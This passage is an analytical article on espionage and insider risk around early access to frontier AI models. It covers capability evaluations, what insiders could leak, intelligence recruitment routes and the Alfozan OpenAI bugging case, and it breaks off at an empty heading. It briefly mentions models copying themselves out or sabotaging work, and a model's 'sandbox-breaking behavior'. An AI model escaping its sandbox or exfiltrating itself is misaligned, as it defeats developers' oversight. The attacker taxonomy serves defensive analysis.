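# Insider and espionage risk for researchers with early access to dangerous AI capabilities

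## Who gets early access, and what they could give away

AI companies use their most capable models internally before they sell them. Staff run a new model on the company's own code and research, outside specialists test it for hazards, and sometimes a few customers start using it before the company announces it. Early access means using a model, or knowing how it works, before general release or without the limits the developer places on the public version. Access without those limits became more important during 2026, because developers now release some models in two forms and keep the less restricted form for a small, approved group.

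A person with early access can hand over things that ordinary customers can't buy. The most concerning recipients are state-linked actors, meaning intelligence services and people or groups working for or with them. These actors may try to recruit someone who already has access by persuading, paying or coercing them. They may also try elicitation, which means drawing out sensitive information in seemingly ordinary conversation.

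### What counts as a dangerous capability

A model has a dangerous capability if it can give real help with gravely harmful acts, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems or making a biological weapon. Developers set their own thresholds for these capabilities and judge their own models against them, so the published judgments come from companies with an interest in appearing both capable and careful.

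OpenAI reached one such verdict on 1 September 2026. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra, then days from release, "Critical" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for severe risks. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level. A model qualifies if it can either find and exploit zero-day flaws (flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems with no human involved, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

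Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the test had leaked into the training data, so it assembled 20 severe, more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra far outdid its predecessor on these too, and it found and used two zero-day flaws in the process. In a separate exercise under human experts, it built a complete attack on a hardened browser, in which opening one HTML file let the attacker run commands on the host machine. OpenAI obtained the benchmark results with the settings of Daybreak Blue, its access tier for defensive security work, not those of the public product. A second Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, followed on 5 November. OpenAI built it to find and exploit security flaws and released it to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI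 launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. The public received Claude Fable 5, with classifiers (automatic filters) that block hazardous requests in biology and cybersecurity. A small number of trusted partners received Claude Mythos 5, without the relevant filters. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for the pair that the unsafeguarded Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in chemical and biological work. An unsafeguarded model is one whose refusals or misuse filters the developer has removed or reduced, usually for testing. The company still judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its upper threshold, at which a model could replace the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a novel weapon, but it found this judgment much less clear than for earlier models.

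The strongest single piece of evidence came from a harmless task in which six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered strain of rice blast, a crop fungus. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all the specialist pairs on scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the same work would take 40 to 95 working days without AI tools. The time comparison rests on those estimates, and six pairs is a small sample. Chemists who tested the model also reported that it made arithmetic errors and presented invented quantities as confidently as sourced ones.

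Anthropic added that a highly sophisticated state actor that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching these unsafeguarded biological capabilities, for instance by stealing the model. The company did not believe at the time that such actors were prioritising this. It has since replaced Mythos 5 twice. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the newest version, Mythos 5.2, rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software flaws in Anthropic's own test. Mythos 5.1 rediscovered 78.3%, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

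### Insiders

An insider is someone whose authorised access lets them harm an organisation, on purpose or unwittingly. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide for AI companies and regulators, describes staff and contractors who might misuse, steal or maliciously alter a model, possibly working with a foreign government or a criminal group. The motives it mentions include personal grievance, ideology and espionage.

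Insiders come to do harm in different ways. A malicious insider acts on their own motives, like an engineer who misses a promotion and copies the training code before resigning. A recruited or coerced insider takes the job in good faith but is later persuaded or pressured into doing harm, like a tester in debt who accepts money to ask an unreleased model a stranger's questions. Intelligence services can also plant someone, such as a systems administrator who applies for the job on a handler's instructions. An unwitting insider intends no harm, like a researcher who explains to a friendly stranger at a conference why last month's training run failed.

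A check at the time of hiring may identify a plant, although Delaney and colleagues warn that foreign agents are difficult to catch. It cannot reveal a debt that someone will run up three years later, and an unwitting insider has no bad intention to discover. This is one reason why organisations combine vetting with access limits, monitoring, training, staff support and investigation in an insider-risk programme.

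The term "insider" is now also applied to software. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should guard against "insider threats" that include a model copying itself out of the company or sabotaging its work. Below, "insider" always means a person.

### Who has access, and how early

Six groups commonly get early access to a model. Developers publish few dates, so some of the times below are estimates based on the kind of work each group does.

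| Group | What they do | Roughly how early |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff | Design, train and study the model | From the first plans; six weeks to six months of internal use before launch in the known cases |
| Security and infrastructure staff | Run and protect the machines that hold the model | From the start of training, and for as long as the company keeps the model |
| Contractors | Rate answers, try to provoke harmful ones, help run systems | During training and testing, so probably weeks to months |
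| Outside testers | Evaluate the model for hazards | About three weeks in one known case |
| Government evaluators | Test for risks to public safety and national security | Before release, probably by weeks |
| Selected customers | Use the model for defence or research | Up to two months before a public version with added limits; some never lose their advantage |

Figures for how long staff have early access come from two models. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch, according to Delaney and colleagues. Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the first of the Mythos line, internally on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. Outside testers are people who get early access to evaluate or use a model but don't work for its developer. The clearest figure for them comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what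 AI systems can do, which had GPT-5 for three weeks before the public did.

Outsiders can get deep access to a model, even if only briefly. Most of the specialists who examined Mythos 5 for chemical and biological hazards used an early version without its harmlessness safeguards, because testers learn little about a model's knowledge when it refuses to answer. Two of Anthropic's trials alone gave that version to 22 participants: five teams of three in a biological exercise and seven chemists in a separate one. Other panels, including one from the consultancy Deloitte, did similar work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested Mythos 5, and it examined the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release. Anthropic also recruits lower-level workers through data-work platforms to choose between a model's answers and to attack its safeguards.

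The number of people with early access grows quickly once customers are included. Anthropic first limited Mythos to certain government agencies, financial institutions and major software providers, and the public got Fable two months later, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shares Mythos with defenders of important software, later added about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Each organisation has employees with their own debts and loyalties, and Anthropic did not hire any of them.

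Comparing GPT-5's three weeks of early access with GPT-4's six months doesn't show that the window is shrinking, because the first figure covers an outside tester and the second covers OpenAI's own use. OpenAI's staff may well have had GPT-5 for longer. Delaney and colleagues see pressure for the window to widen, because a developer whose model speeds up AI research has a reason to keep it from competitors. Safety testing can also lengthen the window, since insiders can use a model during testing and the public cannot. Dianne Penn, who leads research product management at Anthropic, said the company gave its 5.2 models longer testing periods.

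### What an insider could give away

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it without the developer. They can be copied over a network or onto a storage device, and the developer can't recall the copy. The new holder can retrain the model to remove its remaining refusals, and the developer can neither see what the model is doing nor switch it off. The only remedy is to wait for newer models to eventually overtake the stolen one, which happens slowly enough that Delaney and colleagues want companies to also count the people who can access the weights of retired but highly capable models.

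The danger continues after general release. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, and the classifiers that separate the two products work as filters on top, so someone who stole the public product's weights would probably have the restricted product too. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* of 30 November 2026, the company moved the start of training for its next generation of models from November to January, partly to improve its protection of model weights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay precautionary and said that no security incident had prompted it.

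Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design knowledge behind a model. A rival with its own computers might prefer them to the weights, because it can apply a good training method to its future models. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research institute RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) stress that this knowledge is spread over code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads. They identify 44 ways to attack it. An employee can pass on some insights with a few lines of code, a photograph of a screen or a short conversation, and speech leaves no entry in a log. The company cannot undo the loss and may never learn of it. It can make each leak smaller beforehand through compartmentalisation, which means giving each person access only to the information their work requires. This is the central principle of the scheme in the RAND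 study.

An insider who never gets access to the weights may still be able to use a model without safeguards. The simplest abuse is to ask it questions for someone else and pass on the answers, or to lend out the account. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports an OpenAI comparison that shows how much safeguards matter. On RemoteExploitBench, a test of attacks on remote machines, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra refused all of them even with Daybreak Blue access. These are different models, so safeguards need not explain the entire gap, but Astra's refusals explain a lot of it. This loss is partly reversible because the developer can close the account and cut off further answers, but the outsider keeps those already passed on. With enough of these answers, a competitor can also train its own model on them, a practice known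 as distillation.

Testing also produces unpublished findings, some of which could be used directly in attacks. The two zero-day flaws that Astra used in its V8 test were still being disclosed to the software's maintainers when OpenAI announced them. OpenAI also said that GPT-6 Cyber had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the kernel of Linux, the operating system on which much of the internet runs, and that 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. By the model's launch, the company had disclosed 304 critical findings to the maintainers and was still working on other fixes. If the 588 flaws and the 304 findings are counted the same way, that disclosure did not cover at least 284 previously unknown flaws with working exploits. Outside testers find such flaws too. In tests on a mock power plant, the industrial security company Dragos found two unknown flaws in software that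 manages the settings of protective relays, which tell circuit breakers when to trip.

The details of a flaw like this fit in a short message or a photograph. The secret is worth little once the maker has issued a fix and users have installed it, so this is the most recoverable of the losses, provided nobody has used the flaw in the meantime. Other models may also be able to find the same flaw. A security firm told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found had been missed by every other leading model it tried, which implies that each of the rest had been found by at least one of those models. Biological findings are worse to lose, because no software update can make them harmless. Expert testers steered Mythos 5 through catastrophic scenarios and rated most of the results feasible.

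People with early access also know the company's plans and their colleagues. Some of Amodei's staff must have known about the delay to Anthropic's next models, and the transfer of dozens of employees from model development to cybersecurity and monitoring, before he announced them. They would also know who administers which system, which checks people tend to skip, and who is short of money or angry with a manager. Delaney and colleagues would put the details of a company's defences against insiders in a confidential annex for regulators, because a malicious insider could exploit them. People give away most of this knowledge in conversation, often without thinking of it as secret. After a leak, a company can change a date or a procedure, with some disruption, but it cannot make an outsider forget the name of an unhappy engineer with access to the weights, whom a recruiter would approach first.

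## Why an intelligence service might target these people

Before a recruiter goes looking for an unhappy engineer, an intelligence service must have decided that AI companies are worth the trouble. The argument that a service would decide this has five premises:

1. People with early access can reach things that are valuable to a state.
2. Few others can reach them.
3. Strong technical defences make a person the cheaper way in.
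4. A service can identify these people and approach them.
5. The service, or a company it helps, can use what it gets.

Together, these premises imply that an intelligence service has a motive and an opportunity to target these researchers. They don't show that any service has done so, and the premise about cost is weaker than the others.

### What a state would gain

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). Newer models have probably cost far more to train, since the computing power used to train leading models has grown roughly fivefold a year.

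Between 2012 and 2023, algorithmic insights halved the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. That is a factor of about 2.8 per year, so a developer who obtained a year of a rival's techniques could do the same work with roughly a third of the chips. This matters most to a country that can't buy the best chips. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Anthropic CEO Amodei wants the restrictions to continue, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

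The best public evidence that a foreign AI industry wants American capabilities, and can use them, concerns distillation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They wrote that this significantly shortened the companies' development times and cut their costs, and that one of the six, Moonshot AI, used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and the agencies published in September, so Moonshot needed about three months at most.

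China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation, WYSO reports. Even if the agencies are right, they accuse companies, and claim only that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. That would not show an intelligence service recruiting an employee. The accusations do support the premise about use, because these companies evidently have the computers and engineers to turn the outputs of American models into new models.

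The resources a thief needs depend on what they steal. In Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, said that someone who steals a chipmaker's secrets still has to build the hardware, while stolen AI code can be reused quickly. His point applies better to weights than to insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe only helps someone with the computing power, data and engineers to use it, though a thief without them could sell it. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who stole the method before publication would not have gained a model to run, but could have used the method to improve every model they trained afterwards. Zero-day flaws require the fewest additional resources, since an intelligence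 service can use them itself.

RAND's researchers argue that most work with weights doesn't require the ability to read the whole file, so a company can limit that ability to a small group. Many more people need to know a model's architecture. An intelligence service might target the small group because nobody else can read the whole file. It might also target the larger group, which probably includes somebody in difficulty who may be easier to recruit.

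### Five levels of attacker

Whether an intelligence service needs fewer resources to get in through a company's people depends on which attacks the company's technical defences can withstand. RAND sorted attacks into five levels of operational capacity (OC), according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same scale.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
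|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security skills | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups and industrial spies; also insiders |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, including in human intelligence | A year | Up to $10 million | Many intelligence agencies and leading state-backed groups |
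| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for a handful of top priorities |

The budgets define the levels and aren't estimates of what it would cost to steal from a particular company. The leading countries can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, each with a hundred specialists working for a year, so an AI company could face one even if it isn't a state's top priority.

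An insider acting alone counts as OC3, despite having much less money and skill than a ten-person outside team, because a company has to invest about as much to defend against either. The insider already has a badge, an account and colleagues who answer questions, while the outside team starts with no access to the organisation. An intelligence service that recruits an insider combines that person's access with its own resources, which at OC4 include legal cover and the ability to intercept communications.

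### Routes that run through people

RAND's study listed 38 routes to a model's weights, and the 2026 study's list of 44 covers routes to algorithmic insights. Seven of the 44 fall under human intelligence, meaning attacks that work by influencing people:

- **Bribes and cooperation.** The service pays or persuades someone, who may already be angry or share its cause.
- **Extortion.** Often the service creates its own leverage. It asks for a small favour that seems harmless, then reveals that the favour was an offence and threatens to report it.
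- **Seduction.** An agent begins a romantic relationship, sometimes a long one, to get information.
- **Candidate placement.** The service trains its own agent and helps that person become a strong applicant.
- **Organisational leverage.** An investment or grant gives the service a hold over the whole company.
- **Former employees.** They keep what they know, and may pass it on without realising that it is secret.
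- **Elicitation.** The employee enjoys a technical conversation and never learns its purpose.

The 2024 list had no entries for seduction, former employees or elicitation. Employees can also enable other kinds of attack, for example by giving a password to a caller who claims to be from technical support, or by reading a confidential document next to a stranger on a train.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who consistently ranked human intelligence as the highest-priority threat and judged that even an OC1 amateur could exploit former employees or trick staff into giving up their credentials. The 32 experts RAND interviewed for the earlier study also generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. But they disagreed widely about how feasible the human-intelligence routes were, and for all routes they disagreed more about capable states than about lesser attackers.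 The studies may differ because they considered different assets, since a spy can learn a technique through conversation but can't obtain a file of several terabytes that way.

These are judgements of feasibility, and neither study compares the cost of recruiting someone with the cost of a hack. Historical cases can't easily settle which is cheaper, because many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A count of known cases would therefore be too low, though outsiders can't check what the experts said. Recruitment is most plausibly cheaper when a company has hardened its computers but done little about the risk from its staff. Some start-ups were in this position in 2024. John Carlin, a former Justice Department official who advised smaller companies, told Axios that some of them "just haven't thought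 about it at all".

Researchers with early access are easy to find and approach. They publish papers under their names and give talks, and companies name some of their testing partners in public documents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that frontier researchers form a fairly small community, are used to discussing their work openly, and meet at conferences and dinners where they are less careful than in the office. An approach can still fail, however easy it is to make.

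### Why insights are harder to contain than weights

A company can keep model weights on a few guarded servers, forbid copies on laptops, and watch for large transfers. A one-terabyte model is more than 300 million times larger than a page of notes, which takes up about three kilobytes and would not stand out in ordinary network traffic.

Companies also have to share techniques with the people who apply them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four properties that determine how exposed an insight is: how large and complex it is, how many people need it, where it is recorded, and how much outsiders can infer from the model's behaviour. A tuning trick that fits in two sentences is easier to carry away than a training system of tens of thousands of lines of code, and engineers all over the company may use it every day.

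The researchers found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. For example, the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A company therefore can't protect only a few large secrets. A coding assistant with access to all of the company's code may also suggest a secret technique to an employee who isn't supposed to know it, and a recruited insider could search for such leaks deliberately.

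### How quickly the advantage expires

A state willing to wait could use a free substitute instead of stealing a model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, and these models have been catching up with closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the open models are also much cheaper to run and that users can easily bypass their safeguards. If a service spent a year recruiting someone to steal a particular model, an equivalent might be free to download by then.

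AISI's figures start from the release date, but an insider can act before then. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before announcing it, and adding that time gives a lead of about five and a half to eight and a half months. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before release, which would give a lead of ten to thirteen months. These estimates are rough because they add the lag of recent models to the pre-release periods of particular launches.

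The AISI comparison also covers only cyber tasks, so similar results there don't imply equal ability at everything an attacker might want. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, later tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench. The model outperformed GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin and couldn't complete the hardest levels, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. If so, the skills that matter most to an attacker may be among the last that open models acquire.

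A few months are enough for some purposes. A service can use an unpatched flaw on the day it learns of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect some insights to lose their value within weeks and others to keep it for years. An insider who stays in their job can also hand over the next model when the last one is out of date. So even if a single model goes out of date too quickly to justify an expensive operation to steal it, recruiting someone who will be at the company for years may still be worthwhile.

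### Cheaper ways in

Hacking may well cost a state less than recruitment. Estimates of an attack's cost often include developing the tools, but as RAND explains, a state that already has them pays far less to reuse them. China also seems to have plenty of hackers. RAND infers from remarks by Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, that the country has more than 175,000. Recruitment is slower, and the target may report it.

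Distillation costs even less. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe companies that buy premium subscriptions in bulk, share them among teams of developers and send questions through intermediaries to hide their origin. Anyone who wants a public model's answers is almost certainly better off doing this than recruiting an employee.

But distillation works only on models the distiller can query. A subscription doesn't provide the weights, a model still in testing, or a version without safeguards that the developer reserves for vetted customers. Hackers could reach all of these, but they can't copy what a researcher has never written down. They may also need an insider's help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat recruitment as one possible step in a larger attack, for example to get hackers into a network.

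Better technical defences would make recruitment relatively more attractive. The agencies want developers to give suspected distillers altered answers or quietly switch them to a weaker model, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). If this works, distillation will yield less and states will have more reason to try other methods, though they might choose hacking over recruitment. The objection about cost therefore holds for much of what a state could want. It fails mainly for unwritten knowledge and for systems that hackers can't enter without help.

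### Knowledge that moves with people

Researchers take a great deal of knowledge with them when they move from one company to another. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Like anyone who joins a competitor, he still remembered his earlier work. A foreign company that wants American techniques can also offer a job to a researcher at an American company.

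Researchers' movement between companies weakens the case for recruiting someone to obtain techniques that several companies already know. It matters less for a closely held technique, and hardly at all for weights or unpatched flaws. A researcher who stays can also report on new work, while the knowledge of one who leaves goes out of date. Most of this movement may also benefit other companies in the same country, which does little to help a foreign service unless it has a source at those companies too.

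### What headcount does to the odds

Suppose, for illustration, that each person has a 0.1% chance of secretly helping an outside service, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person in a group of n is doing so is then 1 − 0.999^n. This is about 5% for a group of 50 and about 95% for a group of 3,000, even though the individuals in both groups are equally trustworthy.

In October 2026, a month after leaving Anthropic with a public warning about the pace of AI development, Coxon told the podcaster Patrick Bet-David that China already had spies inside OpenAI and Anthropic. When pressed, he said he was "90% sure", according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. He said people inside the companies discuss this, sometimes as a joke. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar "90% seguro* (2026) reports that he named nobody, rejected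 a witch hunt and admitted he was no expert in security procedures. 聯合新聞網's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜*, a Taiwanese account of reporting by the South China Morning Post, notes that Coxon gave no evidence and that Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim very irresponsible.

For a 90% chance of at least one spy in a pool of 3,000 people, each person would need only about a 1 in 1,300 chance of being one (1 − (1 − p)^3000 = 0.9, so p ≈ 0.00077). If Coxon meant at least one spy in each of two companies with 3,000 people each, that chance would have to be about 1 in 1,010. The pool size is also illustrative.

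| Chance for each person | At least one among 50 | At least one among 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,300 | 4% | 90% |
| 1 in 30,000 | 0.2% | 10% |

Coxon's figure is plausible because it doesn't require many spies. But the calculation can't confirm it, since the result depends almost entirely on a rate that nobody knows. If the rate were 1 in 30,000, his 90% would become 10%, and he has said nothing in public that supports one rate over the other. His having worked at both companies is also weak evidence, because a competent spy would hide their spying from colleagues.

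The calculation also doesn't account for what a spy could access. If only 50 of the 3,000 can copy the weights, a rate of 1 in 1,300 gives a 4% chance that one of those 50 is a spy. The rate doesn't help identify anyone, either. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of top AI researchers working in the United States come from China, according to 聯合新聞網. The same share of 3,000 people would be 1,140. Coxon's rate implies two or three spies among the 3,000, and even if all of them belonged to that group, more than 99.7% of the group would be innocent.

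Employees' chances of being spies are probably not independent, because a service's decision to target a company affects everyone there. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a service targets the company, and each employee has a 0.2% chance of being a spy if it does and no chance otherwise. The average chance per employee is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one spy among 3,000 people falls from 95% to about 50%. Recruits who bring in their friends have a similar effect, because they concentrate the same number of spies in fewer places.

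The chance of at least one spy can also be higher if recruitments are not independent. A determined service might keep trying until it had exactly one source and then stop to avoid discovery. Such a service would be certain to have a spy in a group of 3,000 people, whereas independent recruitment at the same average rate of 1 in 3,000 would give a 63% chance of at least one.

### A staff researcher and an outside tester as targets

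An intelligence service would gain different things from a researcher who has spent two years improving a company's training methods and a biologist hired for three weeks to test an unsafeguarded model. The researcher knows techniques that will shape several future models, and why other techniques failed. The biologist knows none of this but can ask the model questions that it would refuse to answer for the public, and will see which dangerous tasks it can do. The service would have only three weeks to exploit the biologist's account, unless the company hires the biologist again for the next model.

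The researcher probably has more protection than the biologist, because they work mainly on the company's machines and among colleagues who might notice a change in behaviour. The biologist may work from home or a university office, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that physical security tends to be weaker in homes, shared offices and hotels than in controlled buildings. The company can partly make up for this by recording every question the biologist puts to the model, but it can't record what the biologist later tells a friend. Testers at a government institute may be better protected than either.

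Researchers are easier to find than testers because they publish papers, give talks and work for well-known employers. A tester's name may never appear in public, but if a company names the consultancy or institute that did the testing, an intelligence service can look for the few people there with the right expertise.

Both may have debts, grievances, or relatives whom a foreign government can threaten. The researcher might also resent a manager or object to the company's plans. The biologist may depend on short contracts for income, and outside experts routinely accept paid consulting, so an offer of money for an hour's conversation would seem less strange to the biologist than to an employee. If one careless answer then broke a confidentiality agreement, the service could use it to threaten the biologist.

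A service that wanted to improve its country's own models would do better to recruit the researcher than the tester. To get the model weights, it might instead look for an engineer who runs the servers. The tester makes most sense as a target for a service that wants a few answers from an unsafeguarded model, or details of an unpatched flaw, and wants them soon.

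## Court cases against technology company employees

Criminal cases are better evidence that an intelligence service has acted than motive and opportunity are, because prosecutors have to accuse a named person of particular acts and the defence can answer them. The three American prosecutions closest to the danger described so far concern an engineer at OpenAI, who is awaiting trial, an engineer at Google, and two employees of Twitter. A jury found that one of the Twitter employees had acted as an agent of a foreign government, but nobody has proved this of either engineer.

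### Abdulrahman Alfozan and OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, joined OpenAI's product team as a lead engineer in July 2025, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). He had a degree from MIT and a recent master's from Berkeley, and had been a permanent US resident since 2020. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that prosecutors put his pay at $385,000 a year, plus $2.2 million in equity when he joined. He also had no criminal record, so a check for low pay or past convictions would not have flagged him.

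On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company concluded that it had been there for about two days. Executives used the room to discuss research, product plans and dealings with governments. Alfozan was not authorised to attend meetings there, according to The Tribune's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device*.

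Some accounts confuse the planting of the recorder with later video footage. A photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* describes Alfozan planting it on 5 October, but staff had found it five days earlier. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) explains that the room had no security camera when the recorder was installed. Cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times in September. On 5 October a camera inside the room, evidently added in the meantime, filmed him entering and looking behind the television. The same day he left a bag unattended in another room. Security staff opened it and found his wallet, his identification and a similar recorder.

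The public evidence includes film of a man looking at the place where a device had been, but no film of anyone installing the device. Prosecutors infer the rest from this film, the bag and his searches. OpenAI said it had used its own models to understand the recorder and trace it to an employee, but it didn't describe the method. The company presented this as an example of AI helping with security, which also promotes its product.

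The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced a single charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. The charge doesn't require prosecutors to prove whom the recordings were for. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty.

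#### The prosecution's account

Prosecutors say Alfozan used AI to plan the recording. Between 24 and 30 September, someone used a chatbot account in his wife's name to ask how to build, hide and remotely operate a continuous recorder, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. Alfozan also allegedly used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars, and where executives met outside partners.

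Prosecutors say former OpenAI engineer Alfozan asked an internal company tool about meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, and had access to a folder named "Saudi Gov Docs". These details come from UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, which relays reporting by Fortune. Investigators also found photographs on his phone of another concealed recorder and of equipment in other OpenAI meeting rooms. His notes suggested he meant to collect the devices before leaving the company.

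Throughout 2025 and 2026, Alfozan exchanged WhatsApp messages, most recently on 5 October, with a member of the Saudi royal family who repeatedly urged him to join a new Saudi AI initiative and wrote that the kingdom needed him more than the United States did. Alfozan agreed but said he would stay until his stock vested. He had a one-way ticket to fly to Riyadh with his wife and infant son on 12 October. After the arrest, his wife and son left on 10 October with tickets that a Saudi military official had bought, according to prosecutors.

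The National describes the recorder as a thumb-sized development board from a Chinese manufacturer, with a microphone and a memory card. Hobbyists worldwide buy such boards, so its origin is not evidence of Chinese involvement. OpenAI called the device sophisticated, citing its encryption, but the hardware was modest. If the allegations are true, the hard part was getting into the room, and Alfozan's job already gave him access to the building.

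#### The defence and the November concession

Alfozan's lawyers said that he had lived in the United States for 15 years and had a citizenship interview on 6 November, which would make little sense if he were leaving for good. They offered $1 million in assets as security. He was also due to begin two months of parental leave in October, which could explain a trip home with a newborn but not a one-way ticket.

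Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused bail on 19 October because he saw a significant risk that Alfozan would not return to court. The United States has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay whatever bail the court set and to issue Alfozan no travel documents. The offer seems to have counted against him, because Tse thought a $1 million bond might mean little to someone with access to far more money.

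In their filing for that hearing, prosecutors wrote that Alfozan might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, and that "additional serious charges" might follow. Attorney General Todd Blanche had been less cautious, calling the case an alleged attempt by a Saudi national to steal sensitive communications and speaking of a serious threat to national security.

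About five weeks after the charge became public, prosecutors conceded in court that they knew of no evidence of spying, trade-secret theft or work for a foreign government on Alfozan's part. On 24 November Tse ordered his release, remarking that for the moment the case involved "no spy story", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*, which cites the New York Times. Alfozan had to pay half of the $1 million bond, and three old friends guaranteed the rest. He also had to wear a GPS ankle monitor, obey a curfew and stay in the Northern District of California.

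At the same hearing, the prosecutor Nick Parker said that one of Alfozan's devices held 540 recordings, including dozens made during OpenAI meetings. A recorder that starts when someone speaks can split one meeting into many files, so these recordings may come from a smaller number of meetings. If any of these recordings predate 28 September, someone had been recording inside OpenAI for longer than the two days the company first described.

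Parker also said that Alfozan had trade-secret material on his computer. That statement and the previous week's concession can both be true, because engineers often have good reasons to keep an employer's secrets on a computer. Theft requires more, including an intent to benefit someone other than the owner. It would also matter a great deal whose computer it was and how the material got there. Alfozan's lawyer, David Rizk, predicted that "most or all" of the government's concerns would "prove illusory".

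The next day prosecutors asked a court to revoke the release. They argued that Alfozan's ties to Saudi Arabia, including extensive communications with government officials, gave him a reason to abandon the United States. The hearing on that motion was set for 3 December. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, although the defence plans to seek a delay.

#### What the Saudi contacts are worth as evidence

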